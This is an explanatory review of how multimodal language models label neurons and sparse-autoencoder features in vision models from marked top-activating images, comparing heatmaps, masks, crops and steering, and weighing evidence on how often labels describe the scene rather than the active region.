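# How reliably multimodal language models interpret pictures of neuron activations

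## How a neuron's activity is turned into pictures and then into words

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe, in ordinary language, what the internal parts of another AI model respond to. When the model being studied, called the subject model, processes images, researchers usually collect the photographs that activate one of its parts most strongly and mark where in each photograph the activity lies. They then ask a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, what the marked places have in common. This second model is called the explainer, and its answer, usually a phrase or a single sentence, becomes the part's label.

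A label is useful only if it describes the marked part of the photograph rather than the other things the photograph usually contains. How often explainers get this right depends on what they are labelling and on how researchers choose and mark the photographs and check the labels.

### Neurons, and why researchers often replace them

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. A neuron is one small calculation within a layer. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.666. The function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666.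 The activation changes with the input, so the natural way to study a neuron is to look for the inputs that make its activation large.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

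A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a second, much simpler network, which takes the list of numbers z that the subject model holds at some point in its processing and tries to rebuild that list from a few active parts. In the version that Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used, the two steps are:

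f(z) = TopK(zW + b)

z′ = f(z)D + c

W and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and TopK keeps the largest few entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt list z′ as close to z as possible. Each entry of f(z) is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching row of D is the feature itself, a direction in the subject model's internal representation. Ferrando and colleagues gave their SAEs 8,192 features and allowed 25 of them to be active at a time. This low limit encourages each feature to specialise, so the SAE may split the cat-and-car neuron into a cat feature and a car feature.

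The drawback of SAEs is the number of features they produce. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an SAE with 49,152 features on a single layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Zhang and colleagues used 131,072 features on a layer of the multimodal model LLaVA-NeXT-8B. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that labelling more than 100,000 features by hand is infeasible. This is the main reason for using an explainer.

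Researchers still dispute whether SAE features are cleaner than neurons. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of SAE on three vision models and three datasets and compared the standard measures of SAE quality. Except for three pairs, the measures correlated at most moderately. This matters for labelling because even a perfect explainer will give a muddled feature a poor label.

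The difference between a neuron and a feature usually does not matter here, so "unit" refers to both. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the word broadly enough to include anything inside a network that produces one number for a given input.

### Patches and activation maps

The subject models in recent work are mostly vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of equal squares, or patches, and keep a separate list of numbers for each patch through all their layers. Some grids are much finer than others. Lim and colleagues worked with 14 by 14 patches and Zhang and colleagues with 576 per image. Ferrando and colleagues studied two vision encoders, one in Google's Gemma 3, which yields 4,096 positions per image, and one in InternVL3-14B, which yields 256.

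Running the SAE at every patch gives each feature a grid of values, one per patch, which is the feature's activation map for the image. (In convolutional networks, an older family of vision models, a single neuron already produces such a grid because it slides across the whole image.) Many vision transformers also keep one extra list of numbers, the CLS token, which gathers information from all the patches. A feature found there has one value for the whole image and therefore no map of its own. To locate such features in the picture, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, had to trace them back to the patches that influenced them.

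A made-up example will help with the rest. Suppose a feature fires on branches, and suppose that in the available photographs a bird is usually perched on the branch. One photograph, cut into a coarse 4 by 4 grid, shows an upright bird at the end of a branch that comes in from the right. Its activation map looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | sky, 0 | sky, 0 | bird, 0 | sky, 0 |
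| Row 2 | sky, 0 | sky, 0 | bird, 0 | sky, 0 |
| Row 3 | sky, 0 | sky, 0 | branch, 6 | branch, 2 |
| Row 4 | sky, 0 | sky, 0 | sky, 0 | sky, 0 |

The correct label is something like "a branch". Ferrando and colleagues report a real case much like this one. From the top images, their explainer produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". They then tried steering, adding the feature's direction to the subject model's internal representation while the model processed a blank white image. The new description mentioned dense, intertwining branches with small dark berries, but no bird. Features of this kind are not unusual. Chiaburu and colleagues showed one to survey participants, and most of them named branches without trouble.

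### Choosing the photographs

The pipeline starts by running a dataset through the subject model; Zhang and colleagues used 46,684 images. Each image produces an activation map for every unit, and ranking the images requires reducing each map to one number. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) call the rule for this reduction a summary function in *CLIP-Dissect*. They used the mean over the map but noted that any rule that returns a single number would work.

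Ranking photographs by a feature's mean activation can give a different order from ranking them by its maximum. The bird photograph has a mean of 8/16 = 0.5 and a maximum of 6. In a photograph of a hedge in winter, the same feature might take the value 1 in all sixteen patches, so its mean and maximum would both be 1. The hedge photograph would rank higher by mean, and the bird photograph would rank higher by maximum. Averaging favours pictures in which the thing the feature responds to fills the frame, while the maximum favours pictures in which it is small but strongly present, which leaves more room for something else, such as a bird.

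Most published pipelines use the mean, including those of Zhang and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues. Some papers use different measures for different steps. Lim and colleagues pick their reference images by mean activation, but to find which features matter in a given image, they count the patches where each feature exceeds a small threshold (in the example, 2 for the bird photograph and 16 for the hedge). Chiaburu and colleagues use the mean to select images and the maximum for some other measurements.

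The images with the highest scores are called the top activating images. The explainer normally receives only a few of them, commonly five. In Zhang and colleagues' study, that is roughly one image in nine thousand.

### Heatmap, mask and crop

The five photographs alone don't show the explainer which part of each image activated the neuron, so researchers mark the images in one of three main ways.

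A heatmap lays colour over the photograph according to the activation map. In the example, the first branch patch gets the strongest colour, and the second gets about a third of that strength (2 against 6) if colour scales evenly with activation. The other fourteen patches are unchanged. The explainer sees the entire scene, including the bird, and how strongly the unit responds at each place. Ferrando and colleagues used a green overlay, while Gu and colleagues used a scale from blue for low activation to red for high.

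A mask hides everything outside the active patches. Here it blacks out fourteen of the sixteen squares and leaves the two branch squares visible. The bird disappears, except for any claws or tail feathers that reach into those squares. The difference between the activations of 6 and 2 is also lost, since a plain mask either shows a patch or hides it. The researcher chooses the activation cut-off. Ferrando and colleagues show every patch with activation above zero, which keeps both branch squares. A cut-off at half the maximum would keep only one. Lim and colleagues use a softer version for their own displays, multiplying each patch by its activation, which would leave the weaker branch square visible but dim.

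A crop shows only the active region, as a separate picture. In the example, it is a strip one patch high and two wide, normally enlarged. Unlike the mask, it doesn't show where in the frame the strip was or how much of the frame it filled, and at that magnification bark may be hard to tell from rock or rope. Chiaburu and colleagues use a method close to cropping. They cut each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe each square separately as a close-up. Their explainer then receives only the captions and activation values, not the images.

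### The prompt

The explainer gets written instructions along with the marked images, and these vary between studies. Ferrando and colleagues tell it that a green heatmap highlights the patches showing some element, and ask for one clear sentence about the element that appears in all the images. They also tell it to ignore the colour and to "favor a more general interpretation". Their prompt for masked images is nearly the same but adds a warning about the pixelated look. Zhang and colleagues instruct their explainer, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, to consider only the highlighted regions, and to report that it cannot produce a description if it finds no meaningful pattern or only a few scattered spots.

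These are mid-sized open models by the standards of late 2026. Gu and colleagues are an exception, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the explainer. The procedure has hardly changed even so. Their prompt pairs each original photograph with its overlay, explains that redder regions have higher activation, and asks for the visual property that the overlays consistently highlight. (Older labelling systems, such as Network Dissection and MILAN, relied on fixed lists of concepts or on captioning models trained for the task.)

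### Three ways to arrive at the wrong label

Suppose the explainer labels the branch feature "a bird perched on a branch". This label is wrong, because the feature fires just as well without the bird. The process could have failed in three quite different places, and the label doesn't show which.

The explainer may have misread the marking. The colour is on the branch, but the explainer describes the bird, which is the most noticeable thing in the picture. In that case, the earlier steps worked correctly.

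An activation map records where a unit is active, which may not reveal what makes it active. The same patches can contain several properties. Gu and colleagues found pairs of SAE features that activate on nearly identical images and regions but respond to different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. In one of their examples, the top images suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fit the pose of the tail or the bird being in flight. When the researchers strengthened the feature and turned the result back into an image, the tail became whiter. Even a perfect reader of heatmaps could not have told which property mattered, because all the candidates were inside the marked area. The cause can also lie outside that area, because a vision transformer's patches exchange information at every layer. The value at a branch patch, for example, may depend partly on the bird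 above it.

The remaining possibility is that the chosen photographs happen to share something the neuron does not respond to. If four in five of the photographs with branches also contain a bird, and the five top images are a random sample of them, then all five contain a bird about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). When that happens, the images fit "branch with a bird" as well as "branch". Top images are not a random sample, however, and Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, warn that they show only the extreme end of what a neuron does. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels for text features written from top examples alone were concise and specific but missed much of the feature's other activity. Sampling evenly across all activation levels, however, sometimes gave labels too broad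 to be meaningful.

Ferrando and colleagues use the term "contextual bias" for labels that describe the recurring surroundings instead of the active region. Either a misreading by the explainer or an accident of picture selection can cause it. A better explainer or a clearer marking of the active region helps with misreading, but if every branch in the collection has a bird on it, the collection needs more varied photographs. More photographs will not separate the whiteness of a tail from its pose if white tails always come in that pose. The two faults also make each other worse, because when all five pictures contain a bird, none of them can correct an explainer that mistakenly describes the bird.

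### How researchers score a label

Researchers score labels automatically because there are thousands to check. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all of these scores, though they look very different, compare two lists of numbers. One list holds the unit's activations over a set of items, which may be whole images or single patches. The other holds how well the description applies to each item, according to a person, a model or how someone made the image. Knowing what the scores measure doesn't establish whether they can detect a label that describes the wrong region.

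**Overlap (intersection over union, IoU).** A segmentation model, which outlines whatever a text names, marks the area that matches the description. Call that area B, and call the area where the unit is active A. Then

IoU = (area in both A and B) / (area in A or B or both)

and the result runs from 0 to 1. In the example A is the two branch patches. The description "a branch" gives 2/2 = 1 and "a bird" gives 0/4 = 0. For "a bird perched on a branch" the segmentation model might well outline both things, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. Real values are much lower than 1. Zhang and colleagues, who first shorten the description to its key phrase, report an average of 0.20, against 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Network Dissection accepted a concept for a neuron at anything above 0.04.

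**CLIP similarity.** CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, in such a way that images and fitting texts end up pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CLIP similarity = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

where t stands for the description and v for the image. Ferrando and colleagues first restrict the image to the active patches and then average over the top images. The useful range is narrow. On a scale multiplied by 100, Zhang and colleagues got 23.6 for their labels and 18.2 for random images.

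**The synthetic-image score.** Kopf and colleagues turned the test around. They give the description to an image generator, run the generated pictures through the subject model and see whether the unit responds. The simplest version is the mean activation:

mean synthetic activation = (S₁ + … + Sₙ) / n

where each S is the activation map of one generated image boiled down to a single number, as before. The mean depends on the natural scale of the unit. In the work of Ferrando and colleagues, labels made by the same method from masked images averaged 0.33 at a middle layer of Gemma 3's vision encoder and 1.45 at a later layer, which does not make the later labels four times as good. Kopf and colleagues therefore also divide by the spread: they take the mean on synthetic images, subtract the mean on ordinary control images, and express the difference in standard deviations of the controls.

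AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of the values:

AUROC = (pairs in which the synthetic image scores higher than the control) / (all pairs of one synthetic and one control image)

If three generated images score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and two controls score 0.2 and 0, the generated image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance is 0.5. As a check, Kopf and colleagues used output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each neuron stands for one class. On ResNet18, the true labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47.

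**Detection: precision, recall and F1.** Here a judge, usually another language model, receives only the description and has to pick out the new images that activate the unit. Recall is the share of activating images that the judge picks. Precision is the share of the judge's picks that really activate the unit. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, the branch feature might be active on four of ten new photographs, three with a bird on the branch and one without. Two of the inactive photographs show birds on water. A judge given the description "a bird" picks five photographs as active and is right about three, for a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67. Given "a bird perched on a branch", it picks three and is right about all of them but misses the empty branch, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. Precision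 or recall alone can be misleading. EleutherAI, a research group that builds such pipelines, explains that a description that is too broad has high recall but low precision, while one that is too narrow has high precision but low recall.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the F1 version to a multimodal model, using held-out activating samples and random negatives. Gu and colleagues use a harder variant, in which the judge must choose which of two images has the higher activation. The subject model represents the two images as very similar overall, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. When GPT-5.6-Terra both wrote the text descriptions from top images and acted as judge, it chose correctly 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the dataset and the subject model.

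**Simulation.** The most demanding test asks a model to predict the activations themselves. It comes from work on language models. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the original set-up, from OpenAI's interpretability team in 2023, where an explainer labels a neuron from pieces of text and their activations. To score the label, a model that has only the description predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token (a word or part of a word). The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones p:

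r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are the means. It is 1 for a prediction that rises and falls exactly in step with the truth and around 0 for an unrelated one. In the bird photograph, a simulator that has the description "a branch" and predicts equal activity on both branch patches scores 0.88. It falls short of 1 because it did not foresee the difference between 6 and 2. "A bird perched on a branch", with equal activity predicted on all four patches, scores 0.58, and "a bird" scores −0.13.

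Chiaburu and colleagues applied this score to vision SAEs, using patches in place of tokens. Their simulator, a Gemma model, reads the captions of the sixteen squares and predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each. The best of their 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset averaged 0.43. In a separate run with Gemma 4 12B, the average was 0.35 and fell to −0.01 when they shuffled the captions among the squares, so the score depends on which caption goes with which square. It also agreed somewhat with people doing the same task (correlation 0.62, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.87), though on only 14 images. But captions lose visual detail, and a low score may reflect a vague caption or a weak simulator as easily as a bad label.

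## The view that multimodal models read marked images well enough

Researchers who hold this view think that a good multimodal model, shown a few top activating images with the active regions marked, names what the regions share often enough for its labels to be useful as a collection. For example, the labels are useful if a researcher searches them for features to do with sadness and most of the results really are about sadness. The view allows for many wrong labels, including ones with the contextual bias that Ferrando and colleagues found, and does not imply that any particular label describes the right region.

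### Showing the explainer only the active patches

Zhang and colleagues made the fullest case for this view. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of the 32 layers in LLaVA-NeXT-8B's language model, which processes image patches and words together, so a single feature can respond to both. The training data was about 779,000 examples from LLaVA-NeXT's own training set, and the SAE allowed 256 features to be active at each position. To explain the features, they used LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which has nine times as many parameters as LLaVA-NeXT-8B. This followed earlier work on text, in which researchers used GPT-4 to label neurons in the much smaller GPT-2.

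Zhang and colleagues masked the five top images, which in the earlier example would hide the bird. Much of the argument for the method is that an explainer can hardly describe a bird it can't see. The mask shows which part of the picture the question is about, so the explainer only has to recognise what is still visible. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, make the same argument for red boxes drawn around the active region. They write that because the region is already located, the explainer has to describe only a part rather than a whole scene, which reduces invented details and mentions of the background.

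Zhang and colleagues prompt the explainer to describe only the highlighted regions, in short captions without interpretation, such as "mesh-like structures". They also let it decline when it sees no pattern. Otherwise it would have to invent a common property when given five unrelated fragments. The paper doesn't report how often the explainer, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, declined to label a feature.

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers some informal support from another model, GPT-4o. The researchers gave it an untouched image together with a marked copy. They first marked the copy with a heatmap, then switched to a mask, which gave the most reliable descriptions across a range of concepts. They judged the descriptions by eye and had no correct answers to compare them with.

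### The scores and what they are compared with

Zhang and colleagues scored the labels of 5,000 features, about 4% of the total. A language model sorted the labels into six kinds. The team computed the overlap score and the CLIP similarity on each feature's top five images. For the baseline, they drew five images at random, repeating the draw ten times for overlap and thirty times for CLIP.

| Kind of label | Overlap, top images | Overlap, random images | CLIP, top images | CLIP, random images |
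|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 0.007 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
| Object | 0.19 | 0.005 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Part | 0.21 | 0.007 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Material | 0.39 | 0.01 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 0.007 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.005 | 23.6 | 18.2 |

An overlap of 0.20 is low, since two areas of equal size with that score share only a third of each. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a correct label can still score low. The segmentation model outlines every object that matches the label, while the feature may be active on only part of one. If a feature is active on a quarter of the visible railway track and nowhere else, the label "train tracks" scores 0.25. Colour labels do worst on both measures, and on CLIP they barely beat random images. The measures may partly explain this, since the segmentation model is built to find objects and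 most photographs contain most colours.

Scores also exceed those for random images at other layers and in other subject models. Using three further SAEs and 100 features, Zhang and colleagues measured overlaps of 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32, with CLIP similarities of 22.8, 24.9 and 26.6. Features from Qwen2.5-VL had an overlap of 26.67%, against 0.06% for random images, and a CLIP similarity of 28.0, against 18.2. For InstructBLIP-7B, which represents an image in only 32 positions, they computed only CLIP similarity and got 28.0, against 17.7. Layer 25 had an overlap of 0.20 in the main experiment but 0.31 in the smaller 100-feature experiment, so the SAE's settings and the choice of features evidently affect the score a good deal, even when the labelling procedure stays the same.

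Random images are a weak baseline, though. A sparse feature is inactive on most photographs, so its overlap with anything in a random photograph will be close to zero whether its label is good or bad. Beating this baseline shows that the labels are related to the top images. Showing that they describe the right part of those images would require comparing them with another description of the same images, such as a caption of the whole scene.

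### What people thought of the labels

Few studies in this area have people check whether the labels are right. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluations of SAE features rely largely on proxy measures or on inspecting examples. They instead match features to concepts that people have already annotated in the images, which tests the features rather than an explainer's descriptions of them.

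Zhang and colleagues had two experts judge whether each of 60 labels was consistent with the active region of the image. The experts accepted the labels 75% of the time. Acceptance ranged from 60% to 95% across the six kinds of label and was highest for materials. GPT-4o judged 600 labels on the same question and accepted 89%, with a range of 84% to 100%.

The experts' 75% figure is the most direct evidence for this view because they judged each label against the marked region, not the whole picture. However, it is based on only 60 labels, so the margin of error is about eleven percentage points either way. GPT-4o's higher figure deserves less weight because GPT-4o is itself a multimodal model looking at a marked image. If such models tend to describe the whole scene, GPT-4o will tend to approve labels that do the same.

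It's hard to know how strict the experts were. An expert who sees a marked branch and reads the label "a bird perched on a branch" might reasonably call the two consistent. A simple control would have been to mix in labels from other features and count how many the experts accepted, but the paper describes none.

Pahuja and colleagues also used expert raters. They trained an SAE on features from the vision model DINOv2, using insect photographs from the BIOSCAN-5M collection, and selected units that fire more for one species than for its close relatives. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then described the boxed regions. For each version of the pipeline, three specialists rated 30 descriptions on a five-point scale, and the team adjusted the ratings for harsh and lenient raters. They report that the ratings confirm that the descriptions are biologically plausible. This is a looser standard than the one Zhang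 and colleagues used, because a description of an insect's abdomen can be plausible even when the box is around its leg.

Their side-by-side examples are more direct evidence of whether the explainer uses the marking. Given three plain photographs of the spider *Agyneta straminicola*, the model described the shape, colour and texture of the head, thorax, abdomen and legs, although a spider's head and thorax are fused. When the photographs had boxes, its entire answer was "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." In another example, the researchers replaced the SAE regions with a diffuse heatmap from Grad-CAM, an older method for finding the parts of an image that affect a classification, and the model again described the head, legs and body. So a tight box can shift Qwen2.5-VL-72B's description from the whole animal towards one part, at least for specimens photographed with little else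 in the frame, which are easier than a bird in a flowering tree.

Both groups of experts were judging explainers from 2024 and early 2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### What labels of this quality are good for

Whether 75% is good enough depends on the use. Zhang and colleagues wanted to find features connected with emotions among more than 100,000 candidates. They started from a picture that showed the emotion and had the explainer label only the 30 to 100 features most active on it. A person then chose promising features from the list and tested them by steering. If a quarter of the labels on a list of forty are wrong, the person has to discard ten entries, which is a minor nuisance. But someone trying to establish that a model has no feature for a concept could not rely on such labels, because the feature might be in the collection under the wrong name.

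The shortlist method found features that affect the model in ways that fit their labels. When Zhang and colleagues fixed a "happy" feature at a high value, LLaVA described itself as happy, though it had previously said it has no emotions. LLaVA also wrongly answered yes to a question about Bolivia on a map that did not show the country. Zhang and colleagues traced the error to the wording of the question. They then strengthened a feature labelled as the word "Barcelona" on street signs, hoping to make the model rely more on text in the image, and LLaVA stopped giving the wrong answer. On 100 examples from the benchmark that included this question, fixing a single feature at a high value improved nine answers, worsened two and left 89 unchanged.

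In a more systematic test, the researchers steered 100 features that had object labels while LLaVA answered the question "What do you see in this image?" about a blank white image. Only 11 of the features changed the answer. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the steered answers at 6.36 out of 10, compared with 2.02 for a random selection. The other 89 labels may still be correct, since other features can suppress the effect, but the experiment provides no support for them. Sometimes the effect was related to the label but didn't match it. Steering a feature labelled from pictures of chairs made LLaVA generate a story about a chairman, which suggests that the label described the pictures correctly but was too narrow for the feature.

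Pahuja and colleagues used their labels without checking each one. Their pipeline produced 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images, and they trained BioCLIP, a species-recognition model, on these descriptions. This made BioCLIP better at identifying species in photographs taken in the wild. Training data can help even when it contains many errors, so the improvement supports the claim that the labels are useful in bulk but doesn't establish how accurate individual labels are.

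### Describing each image before comparing them

Supporters of automatic labelling have also found that the explainer does poorly when it gets all the masked images at once. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, reused Zhang and colleagues' image set and the practice of masking inactive patches to study features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model directly for the common concept, it produced a usable summary for 66.4% of the features at layer 5. The share rose to 98.8% when a smaller Qwen3-VL model described each masked image separately and a language model then summarised the descriptions.

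One of the features Liao and colleagues studied responds to Big Ben. The direct prompt produced "no common characteristic" for the masked images, while the two-step method produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". In their explanation, a masked image may show only part of an object or several disconnected pieces, and the direct prompt requires the model to recognise the pieces, ignore the noise, compare the images and generalise at once.

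The 98.8% is the share of features that received a summary, not the share whose summary was correct, and it includes features that the method could name only from text. Some SAE features are muddled and should get no summary, so a method that almost always produces one isn't obviously better. Liao and colleagues also had a language model compare image-based and text-based summaries for the many features that respond to both images and words. With an ordinary SAE, the two summaries agreed for only 29% to 33% of these features, depending on the layer. Their improved SAE raised this to between 32% and 37%. One feature had the image label "pug dog" and the text label "umpire". Some of the disagreement must come from features that do respond to unrelated things, but wrong labels would also produce it.

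Two of their choices also make the explainer's task easier. They favour top images in which the active patches form a coherent region, so the explainer receives the feature's tidiest examples. They also widen each mask by one patch in every direction to provide context, which restores some of the surroundings that masking was supposed to remove. On the coarse grid of the bird photograph, this would uncover the lower half of the bird, but real grids are much finer, so the extra border is thin.

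### Labels with and without heatmaps

If explainers can read marked images, marking should improve their labels. A good label alone does not show that the marking helped, because explainers can sometimes recover a unit's known concept from unmarked images. Testing whether it helped requires labeling the same features from both marked and unmarked images.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, and the follow-up paper *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* repeats it with the same prompts and the same result. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to five top activating samples, each an image and a question about it, and asked it to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ..." In one version it saw the plain images, and in the other it also saw heatmaps. GPT-4o-mini then sorted new samples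 for the detection test, and heatmaps typically raised the F1 by about 0.2. That is a large difference, given that the published examples, such as "facing direction relations" and "top of relations", score 0.7 to 0.8.

The heatmaps, however, show where certain attention heads attend, not where the feature itself is active. Attention heads are the components that control which other positions the model draws on at each point. The researchers used them because they had trained these SAEs on the model's processing of the words in the question, so the features have no activation map over the image. They estimated how much each head contributed to the feature by comparing a normal run with one in which an average embedding replaced every image patch, and the heatmaps show where the highest-scoring heads attend. In the published examples these places make sense. One head in layer 13, for instance,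 repeatedly attends to the relevant objects when the question is whether one thing is on top of another. But a head that influences a feature can also carry information for many other features.

A more serious problem is that the model doing the sorting also saw the heatmaps. The F1 could have risen even if the heatmaps did not improve the descriptions, because a heatmap centred on two adjacent objects is a strong hint that the sample belongs with "beside or next to relations". Writing descriptions with heatmaps and scoring them without would separate the two effects, but neither paper reports doing so.

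A judge may not need to look closely at the images to do the sorting task. Each sample includes its question, and the samples that don't activate the feature are random questions about images. A judge given the description "facing direction relations" could often succeed by checking whether the question contains the word "facing". Both papers report the gain of 0.2 as "early results" and give neither the number of features nor the spread. The later paper calls the labels a qualitative check rather than a main contribution, which seems right.

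These researchers have stronger evidence that their features affect the model's answers. When they removed a feature whose top samples concern the relation "above", LLaVA-MORE's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points on questions about such relations and by 0.1 on general questions about images. The relation's name comes from the dataset, though, so the experiment doesn't depend on what GPT-4o-mini wrote.

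### A test with a newer explainer

The most recent evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, whose judge has to pick which of two similar images activates a feature more strongly. GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from July 2026, served as both explainer and judge. The images in each pair are more alike overall than 99% of random pairs, so a description of the general scene should help little. On ImageNet's everyday photographs, GPT-5.6-Terra chose correctly 74.1% of the time for features from the vision model DINOv3 and 71.1% for features from SigLIP 2. Each test used 5,000 pairs, so both results are far above chance.

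The descriptions also preserved most of the information in the pictures. When the judge saw the top images and their heatmaps instead of the text, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by less than one point. On collections of birds and cars, where features often concern small differences between similar things, its accuracy with the text was lower, between 59.0% and 62.8%, and seeing the pictures instead added one to six points. GPT-5.6-Terra's descriptions are therefore informative about ordinary objects but only slightly informative about fine distinctions, on which the judge was wrong about a third of the time even with the marked pictures.

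Gu and colleagues excluded features with more than 20% of their activation in the background, which they defined as everything outside a box around the main object. The branch feature would probably have been excluded, since most of a branch lies outside the box around the bird. Their results therefore come from features on main objects such as birds and cars, where an explainer biased toward the main object would already focus on the right region.

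## The view that models describe the scene instead of the marked region

The opposing view is based on background features, most of which Gu and colleagues left out of their test. Its supporters think an explainer shown a whole photograph with a coloured overlay tends to describe the main subject, wherever the colour is. If so, its labels for features that respond to branches, lawns or water will name whatever animal is in the photograph.

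Most of the quantitative evidence for this view comes from one experiment by Ferrando and colleagues. Other groups have reported the same kind of mistake, mostly through single examples.

### Two labels for every feature

Ferrando and colleagues trained their SAEs for Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, then labelled the features in two ways. In the first, the explainer saw the five top activating images, marked with either masks or heatmaps. In the second, they used steering with a blank image, so that no photograph could distract the explainer. In both, the explainer was the language model that normally works with the encoder, either Gemma 3 27B or InternVL3-14B.

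The prompts in Ferrando and colleagues' supplement could encourage mistakes. A bird that is in all five photographs fits the request for an element "appearing in all images" as well as the branch does. The instruction to ignore the green colour was presumably meant to prevent labels such as "a green glow", but it could also lead the explainer to disregard the marking altogether. Neither the mask prompt nor the heatmap prompt includes the instruction in Zhang and colleagues' prompt to leave the unmarked parts of the picture out of the answer.

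The team computed the overlap score of both labels on separate ImageNet test images and inspected by hand the 300 features whose scores differed most. They found that the steering label often accurately described a background, while the label from top images named something in the foreground, such as an animal. To count these cases, they had Gemma 3 27B sort every label into "background", "animal" or "other". The table shows how many features had a background label from steering and an animal label from the top images. The last column is for a hybrid method, in which the explainer looks at the marked images while the researchers steer the encoder.

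| Explainer and marking | Animal label from top images | Animal label from hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 125 (47.7%) | 116 (38.6%) |
| InternVL3, masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The Gemma 3 entry for heatmaps contains a misprint. The paper gives a count of 125 out of 300 for both models, which is 41.7%. That matches the percentage for InternVL3, but the percentage for Gemma 3 is 47.7%, which would be 143 features. The paper's text also gives 47.7%, so the percentage is slightly more likely to be right than the count, although an error in the table could easily have been copied into the text.

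The misprint matters most for the hybrid method. Ferrando and colleagues cite its lower figure of 38.6% as a sign that it inherits some of steering's resistance to contextual bias. If the correct starting count is 143 features, the hybrid removed 27 of the animal labels. If it is 125, the hybrid removed nine, about the same as the eight it removed for InternVL3. Replacing the heatmaps with masks removed more than a hundred in either case, so changing the form of marking reduced this kind of error far more than steering did.

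### Why 47.7% is not an error rate

Explainers working from heatmaps mislabeled almost half of the 300 features in the table, but this rate doesn't apply to all features, because the researchers chose these 300 for the disagreement between their labels. Gemma 3's middle layer had 7,690 features in use, so the 300 are about 4% of them. If no other background feature received an animal label, the mislabeled share of the whole layer would be below 2%. The true share could be a good deal higher, but the table doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

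The percentages are shares of all 300 features, including any that steering labelled as animals or as something else, so the table's figure isn't the error rate for background features either. The paper doesn't give the number of features that steering labelled as backgrounds, but the share of them with an animal label must be at least as high as the table's figure. The paper also doesn't specify whether the 300 include features on which the top-image label had the better overlap score.

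A second weakness is that the comparison guarantees steering a perfect score of zero in every row of the original table. The count starts with features that steering labelled as backgrounds, so steering can't have labelled any of them as animals. A feature that steering wrongly labelled as an animal, but that the top images correctly showed to be a lawn, would not appear in the table.

Such errors are quite possible. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues gave three sizes of Gemma 3 the blank image without steering. The 4B and 12B models correctly described a white space, but the 27B model, which wrote the labels in the experiment, described a stylised bird in flight.

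The overlap scores give steering some independent support, because they compare each label with where the feature is active in real photographs. If "branches" matches the active area much better than "bird", the feature probably isn't active on the bird. But this applies only to the features on which steering did better. Averaged over all features, steering's labels overlapped with the active area no better than labels from masked images.

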